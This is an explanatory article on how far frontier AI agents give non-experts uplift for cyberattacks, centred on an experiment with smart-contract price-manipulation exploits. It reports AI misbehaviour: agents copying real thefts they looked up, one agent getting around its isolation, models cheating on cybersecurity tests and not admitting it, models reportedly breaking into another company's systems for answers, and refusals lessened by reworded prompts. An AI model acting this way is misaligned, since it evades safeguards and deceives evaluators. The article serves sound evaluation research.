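# How much frontier AI models help non-expert attackers, and the "last mile" problem in cyberattacks and other skilled harms

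## What uplift, jagged capability and the last mile mean

Breaking into a computer network or making a dangerous pathogen takes skill that most people lack. Researchers who study AI misuse want to know how much AI models change that, and they call the change uplift. A model gives a person uplift if it helps them do something they could not do before, or do it faster. Governments and AI companies increasingly rely on estimates of uplift when they decide whether a model is safe to release.

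A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by its own rules. Thieves regularly steal from these programs, and researchers can test on an ordinary computer whether somebody with no expertise could do the same using only an off-the-shelf AI agent. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tried to answer this narrower version of the question for one difficult class of theft. The answer depends on what the person could have done without the agent and on which parts of the theft the agent does.

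### Uplift and the baseline

Measuring uplift means comparing what someone can do with an AI model to a baseline of what they can do without it. Marginal uplift is uplift against a realistic baseline, which includes what the same person could already do with search engines, existing tools and hired help. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, uses the term "marginal risk" for the same idea and defines it as the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. The guide also notes that malicious people may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model does.

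Some companies write the baseline into their safety policies. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its limits at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, this means uplift to someone outside the field. For cyberattacks, it means uplift that would let a "moderately skilled actor" with about an undergraduate's understanding find valuable new flaws and automate their misuse. A model that only brought complete beginners up to the level of a competent student would not cross the cyberattack threshold.

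A made-up example shows the difference between what a model can do and what it helps a person do. Suppose 100 untrained people each get a week to break into a practice system. With search engines and free tools, 4 of them succeed. Model A succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts when a specialist sets it up and leaves it to run, but only 10 of the 100 people succeed with it. The others set it up badly, stop at the first failure, or cannot tell a good lead from a mistake the model states confidently. Model B never completes the task by itself, but it explains error messages well. Most people had been giving up when they hit those messages, so 30 succeed with Model B.

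| Invented figures, out of 100 | Model alone | People alone | People with the model | Marginal uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Model B | 0 | 4 | 30 | +26 |

A test of the models alone would rank A as more dangerous, but B is far more dangerous when these people use it. The baseline also matters. If only 1 in 100 succeeds without the internet, comparing against people who had no internet would add 3 points to both results, and neither would then be marginal uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The gap between A's two scores should shrink as agents become easier to use, because a person can always try handing over the whole task, but A's score of 60 isn't enough to tell how far it has shrunk.

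Trials with people measure uplift directly. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI model, then compare the results. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the other main methods are automated tests and expert "red-teaming", in which specialists try to draw harmful output from the model. Neither method includes a comparison group working without AI.

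The definitions of these terms are not settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings of "uplift". Some organisations apply it to any gain in human performance, others only to help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. "Baseline" can mean a control group without AI or, more loosely, the same people's scores before they got the AI. Earlier scores cannot replace a control group, because people also improve with practice. The paper also criticises the term "uplift" because it implies that access to AI helps. Access sometimes makes performance worse, as it did for the consultants discussed below.

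### Skill and ability

In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes what people understand from what they can get done. He argues that the two went together until computers separated them. He starts in 1998, when seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but any damage L0pht could have done depended on its members' own skill.

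"Script kiddies" was an insult for people who ran attack tools that others had written, with little idea of how the tools worked. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew beyond the number of people who understood security. Schneier sees AI as a faster version of the same development, now that models can carry out attacks with minimal direction. Downloadable attack tools gave unskilled people uplift long before language models existed, so these tools belong in the baseline, and a model's uplift is only what it adds beyond them.

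Schneier's second argument is about who gains the ability to cause harm. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to bring down a bridge, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He thinks this is because the long process of acquiring such skills also instils a moral code. Someone who gets the ability from a machine skips that process and never joins a profession with norms.

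The essay gives no data for this, and there is another possible explanation. Years of study may weed out impulsive people, and people with careers have more to lose. Under either explanation, a shortcut past the training would let through people it used to stop. Hacking fits the argument less well, because many capable hackers taught themselves outside any profession.

Schneier doubts that companies can keep this shortcut closed. He argues that refusals in commercial models will not work in the long term because people will share open models that have no such guardrails. He also argues that developers cannot train out the dangerous knowledge, since finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding one to attack it. He rates open models as highly as the leading commercial ones, but the best open models trail by some months, so his argument is partly about how long commercial guardrails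 can delay attackers. He concedes that every current system does better in the hands of a skilled attacker. If so, a model may give experts a lot of uplift and novices very little, and uplift measured in one group is a poor guide to uplift in the other.

### Flaws, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a software flaw that somebody could misuse. An exploit is a working program, or a series of transactions on a blockchain, that uses a vulnerability to gain something. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit.

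An agent is an AI model that runs tools, sees the results and continues over many steps. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Scaffolds matter for uplift because a specialist who builds one puts some of their own skill into it. A high score with a custom scaffold therefore shows what a specialist can get out of the model, but a novice using the standard product may get much less.

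In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text, the "flag", from a test system. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives these challenges as an example of two kinds of test. An agent can attempt the challenge alone, which measures the model, or a person can attempt it with the model as an assistant, which is a step towards measuring uplift. A model's reported capture-the-flag score usually comes from the first kind of test.

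### Why smart contracts suit the question

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync, with no company in charge. On some blockchains, of which Ethereum is the best known, developers can add programs called smart contracts, which can hold funds. People who want to lend, borrow or swap currencies send money to a smart contract instead of a bank, and the code determines what each person may take out. Such services are collectively called decentralised finance, or DeFi. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who built a test of AI agents on smart contracts in a research project with Anthropic, compare DeFi services with PayPal's, except that no human is involved.

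A flaw in the code can therefore let an attacker take money directly. In November 2025, an attacker exploited the direction in which Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application, rounded numbers, and withdrew over $120 million of other users' funds. A bank can often freeze or reverse a suspicious payment, but usually nobody has the authority to cancel a transaction once a blockchain has settled it. Victims have to hope that the thief returns the money or that an exchange freezes it before the thief can cash out.

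The code is also open to inspection, though not always in its original form. A blockchain always exposes the compiled version that machines run, but readers can see the original source only if the developer publishes it. Xiao and colleagues describe all of the source code as public, but when they screened 39,000 recently traded token contracts on one blockchain, 23,500 had verified source code.

Because the programs and their balances are on a public ledger, researchers can copy the ledger as it stood at a chosen moment and run the copy on their own machine. The contracts behave there as they did on the real blockchain, and an agent can attack them without touching anyone's money. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, the agent had an hour to work with a command line and a file editor. The test software then ran the agent's exploit and checked whether the agent's balance had risen by at least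 0.1 of the blockchain's own currency. For past thefts, the researchers converted the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Researchers have no comparable copy of a hospital's network and staff, and they can only guess at the dollar value of a stolen patient database.

Xiao and colleagues' method has gaps. It left out thefts that depended on deceiving people or on stolen private keys, the secret codes that control an account. The agent also started with a million units of currency, far more than a novice would have, although real attackers can often borrow large sums for a single transaction. The test ends when the balance goes up, but a real thief would still have to turn traceable tokens into spendable money.

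### Where "jagged" comes from

Agents can be good at one part of a job and poor at another that looks no harder. The term for this, "jagged", comes from an experiment on management consultants. In spring 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023). GPT-4 was the strongest model at the time but is now long out of date.

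About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the tasks (about 92% of the list, against 82% without it) and worked 25.1% faster. Graders also rated their answers higher. The September 2023 working paper put that gain at more than 40%, which is still quoted, but the later journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an average of 32%. The lower figure fits the published group averages of 4.4 out of 10 without AI and 5.7 or 5.9 with it.

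The other half got a business case in which a spreadsheet looked complete but interview notes held details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 plus the instruction. The average drop was 19 percentage points, which appears in the journal abstract, a little misleadingly, as "19% less likely". Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, including the wrong ones.

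The two jobs were similarly difficult for people, but GPT-4 helped with one and hurt with the other. The frontier is called jagged because tasks that look equally hard can fall on either side of it. The researchers picked the business case because GPT-4 had struggled with it in pretests, and it was the only task of its kind. So the experiment shows that such tasks exist and that competent people fail to spot them, but not how common they are.

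On the shoe tasks, consultants who scored below average on a preliminary exercise improved by 43% with AI, and those above average by 17%, which looks especially relevant to novices. Some of that difference is probably an artefact, because people selected for one low score tend to do better the next time anyway. Even the weaker consultants were also an elite by most standards. The journal version cites an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya in which strong performers gained from AI advice and weak ones did worse.

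Ethan Mollick, a co-author, writes in *The Shape of AI*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, that he and his colleagues invented the term. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, credits the AI developer Andrej Karpathy with helping to popularise it. The experiment was about how people performed with AI, but "jagged capability" now usually means that the model itself is better at some tasks than others. Karpathy argues that this happens because developers can train models hardest where a computer can check the answer, so abilities spike around such tasks. If he is right, we should expect models to be especially good at smart contract theft, where a program can check the profit, and results from it may overstate what they can do in messier crimes.

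### The last mile

"Last mile" is an older phrase used in telecommunications and delivery for the final stretch from the network or depot to the customer's door, often the most expensive part per customer. How it entered writing on AI misuse is hard to trace, but for a harmful act it means the steps between knowing that the harm is possible and bringing it about. Park and Gleason's agent failed only at this stage, when it had found the flaw but could not build a profitable exploit. A thief with a working exploit and a stolen database may still have to find a buyer, which is another kind of last mile.

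Where the last mile begins depends on the person as well as the model. A programmer who is new to blockchains may need help only with the exploit, while someone who has never used a command line may get stuck before the agent is running.

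## Why one missing step can stop a whole attack

An attack chain is the series of steps an attacker must complete, in order, to reach a goal. An attacker who fails at any one step fails altogether, however good they are at the rest. A model can therefore help someone with most of an attack and still leave them unable to carry it out.

### Multiplying the steps

The simplest way to quantify this is to multiply the chances of success at each step. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a novice's chances at them are 0.9, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.5. If the steps are independent, meaning success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the novice's chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0135, or 1.35%.

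If a model raises the novice's chance of completing step two from 0.6 to 0.95, the chance of finishing the attack rises to about 2.1%. If the model instead leaves step two at 0.6 and raises step three from 0.05 to 0.7, the chance of finishing rises to 18.9%.

| Invented figures | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Chance of finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice alone | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.35% |
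| With help at step two | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.1% |
| With help at step three | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 18.9% |
| With help at both | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 29.9% |
| With perfect help everywhere except step three | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 5% |

Doubling the chance of success at one step doubles the chance of finishing, so help matters most at the steps with the most room to improve. Perfect help at step two could multiply the novice's overall chance by only 1.67, because the novice already managed that step 60% of the time, while perfect help at step three could multiply it by 20. As the last row shows, a person's chance of finishing can't be higher than their chance of getting through their worst step.

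The value of help at one step also depends on the other steps. Help at step two adds less than one percentage point while step three is missing, but 11 points once something else has fixed step three. A skill that looked harmless when researchers tested it could therefore become dangerous later, without improving, if something else fixes the missing step.

For the same reason, an agent's average progress is a poor guide to whether it finishes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that ends with the theft of data from a protected database. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects several models' results on this test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average but did not complete all 32 in any of its 10 attempts.

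Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, may be a real case of AI helping with the wrong step. Language models write fluent emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found no surge in phishing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase from 2022 to 2023. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email is probably not what limits phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails unconvincing on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case better prose wouldn't help them. But the figures cover only the early period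 after ChatGPT's release, and slow adoption could also explain them.

The weakest step is often hard to identify in advance. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* is one attempt to find it, by estimating the resources attackers need for each phase.

### Who fills whose gaps

In the example, the model makes up for the person's weaknesses, but the person may also have to make up for the model's. Suppose an agent's chances of completing the four steps are 0.95, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.05, so it finishes 3.2% of the time by itself. If the novice takes over step four, where their chance is 0.5, the pair finishes 31.6% of the time, although neither would finish more than about 3% of the time alone. A person whose chance at step four was also 0.05 would not raise the agent's success rate.

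This assumes that people know when to take over from the model. The consultants who did worse with GPT-4 on the business case didn't know, and a novice attacker has even less expertise to judge by.

The arithmetic suggests that people with some skill could gain more from a jagged model than complete beginners. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports a similar view from the security company CrowdStrike, which expects moderately resourced groups to benefit most. Such groups know enough to check and use what a model produces, but previously lacked the resources to work at the speed and scale that AI allows. CrowdStrike sells security products, and it was comparing criminal and state groups, so its judgement is weak evidence about individual novices.

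Changes in training may also have made a model's coding score a worse guide to how well it can help with the rest of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would affect each step of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The experts disagreed sharply about whether a model that is strong at coding would also be better at getting the victim to pay. One argument was that the abilities of older models rose together because they all came from the same broad training on text, so a model that was good at coding was also good at negotiating. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards success at particular tasks, so a model may now be excellent at technical work without being much better at writing, much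 as Karpathy argues.

### Different kinds of help

"Help with a step" can mean several things, and they don't all depend on the person in the same way.

The most basic kind of help is explanation, which works if the person was stopped by ignorance. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe attackers using ordinary chat assistants to answer technical questions, learn about vulnerabilities and debug malicious code. The researchers put 100 realistic requests of this kind to the leading models of the time, which usually complied but were only moderately accurate. A novice may spend a day acting on a wrong answer that a skilled attacker could spot and ask about again.

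A model that writes the code does more of the work, but the person still has to fit it to the target and run it. Its help has to be compared with that of attack tools people can already download. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI mostly replaced pasted code, error checking and cheat sheets, and mostly for people who already had skills. Low-skilled users gained little from AI coding tools compared with the scripts they could already download.

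Third, AI can help a person recover from errors. In the chain model, this gives them another try at a step where they would otherwise have given up. Until recently, people often had to help the AI recover instead. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without a human.

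A beginner may also give up before reaching the hard step, so encouragement and help with setting up can matter even if they teach nothing about that step. Researchers can only measure this effect by watching people, as they did in the 157-person trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Hughes and colleagues doubt that chatbots can replace what newcomers get from hacking communities. They found that new members value the friendships and the identity as much as the knowledge.

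Finally, an agent can do the step itself. The other kinds of help all work through the person, so success still depends on that person's skill. When an agent does the step, its chance of success replaces the person's. If an agent could do every step, a novice and an expert would have nearly the same chance of succeeding, differing only in their ability to start the agent and profit from the result.

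### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Real steps are not independent, because anyone who can do step three is probably a better programmer than most novices, and so probably better at step four too. If 5 in 100 novices can do step three, and those same 5 can do everything else, then 5% of novices finish, even though the average success rates for the four steps could be the same ones that gave 1.35%. When a model helps more people past step three, the people it adds are less skilled, and so more likely to fail at step four than those who got there unaided.

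The remedy is to make each number the chance of completing a step for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. The product is then exact, whether or not the steps are related. Murray and colleagues build their models this way, asking experts to estimate each step assuming the attacker has succeeded at the one before. Good estimates are hard to get, however. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for cyberattacks but say that their figures neglect correlation between stages.

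Dividing an attack into many steps can also make success look too unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that people who are reluctant to assign high probabilities can make almost anything look impossible by dividing it into enough stages. If five steps each succeed 87% of the time, the chance of finishing is about 50%, but a cautious estimator who writes down 70% for each gets 17%. The blogger jefftk, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, accepts that this can mislead people but defends multiplying the probabilities when each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. One safeguard is to count only the steps an attacker needs. Murray and colleagues based their ransomware model on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 categories. They left out three categories, either because an attack could succeed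 without them or because other steps already accounted for them.

An attacker may also have more than one way to do a step. If the novice's usual route through step three works 5% of the time and a separate route works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.95 × 0.7), or 33.5%. This raises the chance of finishing the attack from 1.35% to 9%. An estimate that includes only the usual route will make the attack look harder than it is.

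Attackers can also try again. At 1.35% per attempt, 51 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. But an attacker who doesn't understand a necessary step will fail at it every time. Repetition helps most when luck or the choice of target decides the outcome. Murray and colleagues estimate that a ransomware group of about ten people makes around 200 attempts a year, that about 10% succeed technically, and that about 30% of those successes lead to a payment, which gives about six payments a year. The estimates are based on little data, and the range for the number of attempts runs from 75 to 500, but they show how criminals can tolerate a low success rate when they lose little by failing.

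Attackers may also be able to pay someone else to do the step they can't. Hughes and colleagues describe how cybercrime has split into separate trades since the 2000s, with some groups specialising in breaking into systems and others renting out networks of hijacked computers. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets have begun to sell AI-powered hacking services. Hired help makes attacks more likely to succeed, but it can also make a model's marginal uplift smaller. If the novice could already have hired someone with a 70% chance of completing step three, the baseline was already 18.9%, and a model that does the step equally well only saves them money.

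Buying has its own obstacles, though. Some experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted thought the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware operation was getting accepted. LockBit, a large operation that supplied ransomware to partners, asked them for a deposit of one bitcoin. Technical advice from a model does not give an attacker the money or reputation needed to join.

Defenders may notice a break-in and shut the attacker out between steps, which makes slow or clumsy work riskier. The experts thought AI could help attackers get through the riskiest steps faster, but also that a lot of trial and error could set off alarms. Murray and colleagues do not model how defenders would respond to AI, so their estimates may overstate its effect. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, defenders who halve an attacker's chance at any single step also halve the chance of the whole attack.

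The model also treats each step as a complete success or failure. In practice, an attacker who steals half the data they wanted has still done harm, and even a failed attack can leave the victim with a large cleanup bill.

### Why AI-enabled cybercrime seemed scarce in 2025

In spring 2025, some observers were asking why criminals were not using AI more. The British journalist Jamie Bartlett told ITWeb Brainstorm, in *AI cybercrime threat fails to materialise* (2025), that criminals, like most legitimate businesses, saw AI's potential but were struggling to work out how to use it. He expected this to change within 12 to 18 months. By contrast, Williams argued in *AI and the Democratization of Cybercrime* that AI had already cut the cost of sophisticated attacks to almost nothing.

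One explanation for the apparent scarcity, called the "jagged edge", was that criminals still needed skilled people for the stages that models did badly, so they gained little by switching to AI. A competing explanation was that cybercrime was already efficient and very profitable, so replacing methods that worked might have cost more than it was worth.

If missing steps have been the main obstacle to AI-enabled crime, it should grow quickly once models can carry out every step of an attack. If the main obstacle has been economic, growth should depend more on cost and on whether criminals' existing methods stop being profitable.

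Models have since filled many of the gaps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Anterola and colleagues report that it completed 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the agents of April 2026 had made attack capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In June 2026, Anthropic reported from its analysis of malicious users that working across the whole attack chain was no longer limited to the most sophisticated attackers.

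This fits the jagged-edge explanation, but it doesn't rule out the economic one. Hughes and colleagues found little disruption in the criminal underground, which they attributed partly to existing scripts and services already meeting people's needs. Their paper came out in March 2026, just before the first complete runs. By July, researchers were telling Axios that the barriers to criminal use of AI were starting to fall. They listed restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics. None of these is a step the models couldn't do, so the jagged edge was probably only part of the explanation.

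## Turning a known smart contract flaw into a working exploit

In April 2026, Park and Gleason published an experiment testing whether an ordinary coding agent could find the flaw in a smart contract and then build an exploit that made money. They gave the agent 20 contracts that thieves had already robbed. Whenever the agent failed, it had found the flaw but could not turn it into a profitable exploit.

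Both researchers work for a16z crypto, a venture capital fund with over $7.6 billion in committed capital that invests in crypto startups. It became "a16z Frontier" in October 2026 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops 'crypto' from name of blockchain fund*). The fund has a financial interest in the answer, because evidence that anyone with an AI agent can rob DeFi services would be bad for the businesses it backs. The researchers' main correction to their own results suited that interest by making the agent look less dangerous, but the correction was sound, for reasons given below.

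### Flaws that don't pay

All 20 thefts were price manipulations. DeFi services often calculate an asset's price from the current state of a particular market, so a large enough trade can briefly push the price away from the asset's real value. As an invented example, suppose a service lends up to 80% of the value of a borrower's deposit. A borrower deposits tokens worth $100,000, briefly doubles their apparent price, borrows $160,000 and never repays it. After losing the deposit, the borrower is $60,000 ahead before costs. The service has the flaw regardless, but exploiting it is profitable only if distorting the price costs less than $60,000.

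An attacker who knows that a price can be distorted still has to find a set of transactions that gains more than it costs. Other flaws take less work to exploit, such as when a contract lets the wrong person use one of its functions. Park and Gleason chose price manipulation because it is hard to carry out and has caused some of the most damaging thefts, so the agent's success rates in their tests are probably lower than they would be on smart contract flaws in general.

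Ordinary software has a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory is useful to an attacker only if they can find inputs that corrupt it in a precise way. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note that a "proof of concept" often shows only that an attacker could reach a bug, not that they could do harm with it. Park and Gleason reserve the term for an exploit that makes a profit in simulation.

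*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured the second step by itself, using 898 real flaws in everyday programs, the Linux operating system and the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent got a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn this into an exploit that ran unauthorised code. Codex with GPT-5.4, the combination that Park and Gleason used, succeeded in 54 cases, or 6%. The researchers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws can lead to such an exploit, which would put the success rate at roughly 9% of the possible cases. They had switched off the standard defences for these tests, and when they switched them back on, only 3 of the 54 exploits still worked.

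### The set-up

Park and Gleason took their incidents from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past thefts, and used only those on Ethereum. They removed a few that were mislabelled as price manipulation, which left 20. They tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4 at its "Extra High" reasoning setting. It had standard tools for smart contract developers and a simulated copy of the blockchain as it stood before each theft. The researchers built no special scaffold because they wanted to test something anyone could use.

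For each case, the agent got the contract's address and access to published source code, but no information about how the flaw worked, how to exploit it or which other contracts the theft had involved. Its instructions were to look for a price manipulation flaw in that contract, whereas a thief looking for a new target wouldn't know that a contract had a flaw, let alone what kind. Because all 20 contracts were vulnerable, the experiment also couldn't measure how often the agent would report flaws in contracts that had none.

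An attempt counted as a success if the exploit made more than $100 on the simulated chain. The threshold was originally $10,000, but the agent kept estimating that it couldn't make that much and giving up, even on contracts from which the real thieves had taken over $1 million. With the threshold at $100, it pursued the same strategies for longer and succeeded more often. Park and Gleason infer that some of the earlier failures came from bad profit estimates rather than a lack of ability. That seems likely, but a lower threshold would have raised the success rate even if the agent had behaved as before, and they give no figures that separate the two effects.

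### From 50% to 10%

In the first run, the agent produced a profitable exploit in 10 of the 20 cases. The researchers then found that it had looked up what the real attacker did and modeled its own exploit on the attack. It could do this because the online service that supplied the source code also held records of later transactions, including the original thefts.

They then cut the agent off from the internet and from anything that happened after the chosen moment. It succeeded in 2 of 20 cases, or 10%. This lower figure is the relevant one for attacks on live contracts, because the thief has no record of the theft to look up.

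This is contamination that happens during the test instead of in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls it search-time contamination and describes three levels. In the mildest, the agent's search turns up links that reveal which test it is taking. In the next, the agent finds the source material for the question, and in the worst, it finds the question and its answer. The leak in the smart contract experiment was closest to the worst level, since the record of a theft is a complete worked solution.

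Leaks in other tests have had much smaller effects. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's old test records for cheating. They distinguish "solution contamination", in which a model gets hold of the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, the model succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.3% of the records. On another security test, it succeeded by crashing the target instead of exploiting the intended flaw in at least 4.8%. In Park and Gleason's test, the agent's success rate fell by 40 percentage points when they closed the leak. The effect was probably larger because the answers were easier to reach, as every case had a solution on a service that the agent was already using.

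GPT-5.4 also seems fairly prone to cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of the five models, trying in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures count attempts rather than successes, and AISI reviews the records by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores. Asking the models would not have been enough, because they often failed to admit what they had done.

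Blocking the internet doesn't always solve the problem either. While Park and Gleason were testing their isolated environment, the agent once got around the restrictions and copied the original theft. This would have counted as a success if they hadn't noticed and closed the gap. In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test. Some test designers now look for such openings in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of agents on smart contracts whose developers looked for ways to cheat the scoring before using it.

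Isolation also can't remove what a model learned in training. The thefts were public, so GPT-5.4's training data may have included accounts of some of them. If so, 10% overestimates what it could do without help on contracts it had never encountered, though the score was low even with any such help from training.

### What the guidance added

Park and Gleason next gave the agent written guidance. They had an AI model analyse each of the 20 thefts and record the cause of the flaw and how the attacker used it. From these analyses they compiled a list of flaw types, a procedure for examining a contract, and templates for several kinds of attack. With this guidance, the agent succeeded in 14 of the 20 cases.

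The researchers based the guidance on the same incidents that the agent then had to solve. They wrote it in general terms, so the agent still had to work out each exploit, but it covered every type of flaw in the test. The agent's score is therefore a poor predictor of how it would do on a different set of incidents.

Park and Gleason did this deliberately. They wanted to know how well the agent could do with almost all the relevant knowledge, so they describe the guided condition as a test of the ceiling. That ceiling applies only to this sort of help and this agent, and a stronger model might well exceed it. To forecast how well guidance would work on a new target, researchers would have to write it from one set of thefts and test the agent on another. Park and Gleason acknowledge that they don't know whether their guidance would work on other services.

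The result still helps distinguish a lack of knowledge from difficulty with execution. If the agent had lacked only knowledge, near-complete guidance should have brought it close to 20 out of 20. It failed six times, so something else stopped it in at least some of those cases. Park and Gleason conclude that the bottleneck is the complexity of multi-step exploits rather than a lack of knowledge.

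This goes a bit too far. Guidance raised the number of successes from 2 to 14, so knowledge was enough for the agent to succeed in most of the cases where it had failed alone. The agent could already recognise the flaws but didn't know how people turn them into profit. Gaps in the guidance might also partly explain the six remaining failures, because the researchers found that adding more details about specific cases raised the success rate.

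In these tests, the agent found the flaw close to 100% of the time. When it had found a flaw, it profited from it 10% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time with guidance. Being better at finding flaws would therefore not have improved its results. The weak step in the attack chain is different in other tests, and in EVMbench agents scored best at exploiting flaws.

Park and Gleason's claim that the agent always found the flaw also needs some qualification. It covers all the failures together, without separating guided attempts from unguided ones. The agent had a list that included the right type of flaw in the guided attempts, and even in the unguided ones it knew the general class of flaw and which contract to examine.

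### How the agent failed

Park and Gleason describe three kinds of failure. In one, the agent put together most of the attack but left out a necessary step, without which the theft didn't seem worth the cost. In another, it recognised that someone could distort the price but looked for the profit in the wrong place, found none, and concluded that an attack wasn't possible. In a third, it dropped the right plan after wrongly estimating that it would earn too little.

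These mistakes tended to recur when the researchers ran the same case again, so simply trying again would not have helped much.

In all three cases, the agent wrongly concluded that the attack would be unprofitable. A specialist might be suspicious and check, but a novice would probably accept that conclusion. The mistake also endangers defenders, because a developer who uses an agent to check a contract could come away believing that a real flaw is harmless.

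Other models give up too early as well. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after judging that they couldn't exploit a flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in only 7 of the 898 cases, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 15. Some of these judgements must have been right, since not every flaw in that test can be exploited. In Park and Gleason's experiment, such judgements were always wrong, because a thief had already made money from every contract.

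It isn't clear whether such failures reflect a basic limit of the agents or will disappear as the agents improve, though later evidence suggests the second. In the same test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 120 cases, against 54 for GPT-5.4. In a separate smart contract test, Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview exploited the flaws behind all 12 of the newer thefts.

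### What the experiment can't tell us about novices

Park and Gleason asked what a non-expert could do, but no novices took part. The researchers set up the tools, chose the contracts, wrote the instructions and checked the results themselves. A real beginner would have to do all of this, then carry out the theft on the live blockchain and turn the proceeds into spendable money. The 70% result is even weaker evidence of what a non-expert could do, because specialists who could see the solutions had prepared the guidance. A beginner could perhaps use guidance that a specialist had shared, as script kiddies used other people's attack tools, but it would have to work on contracts that nobody had exploited yet.

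A beginner would also have to deal with the model's safeguards. Park and Gleason's agent sometimes refused the task at first, but did so much less often after they changed their instructions. They took this as a sign that the safeguard would do little against actual misuse. Other safeguards have worked better. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the companies' safety filters off. When they turned on OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5 and used their standard instructions, the filters blocked every attempt. They did not test the filters against someone trying to get past them.

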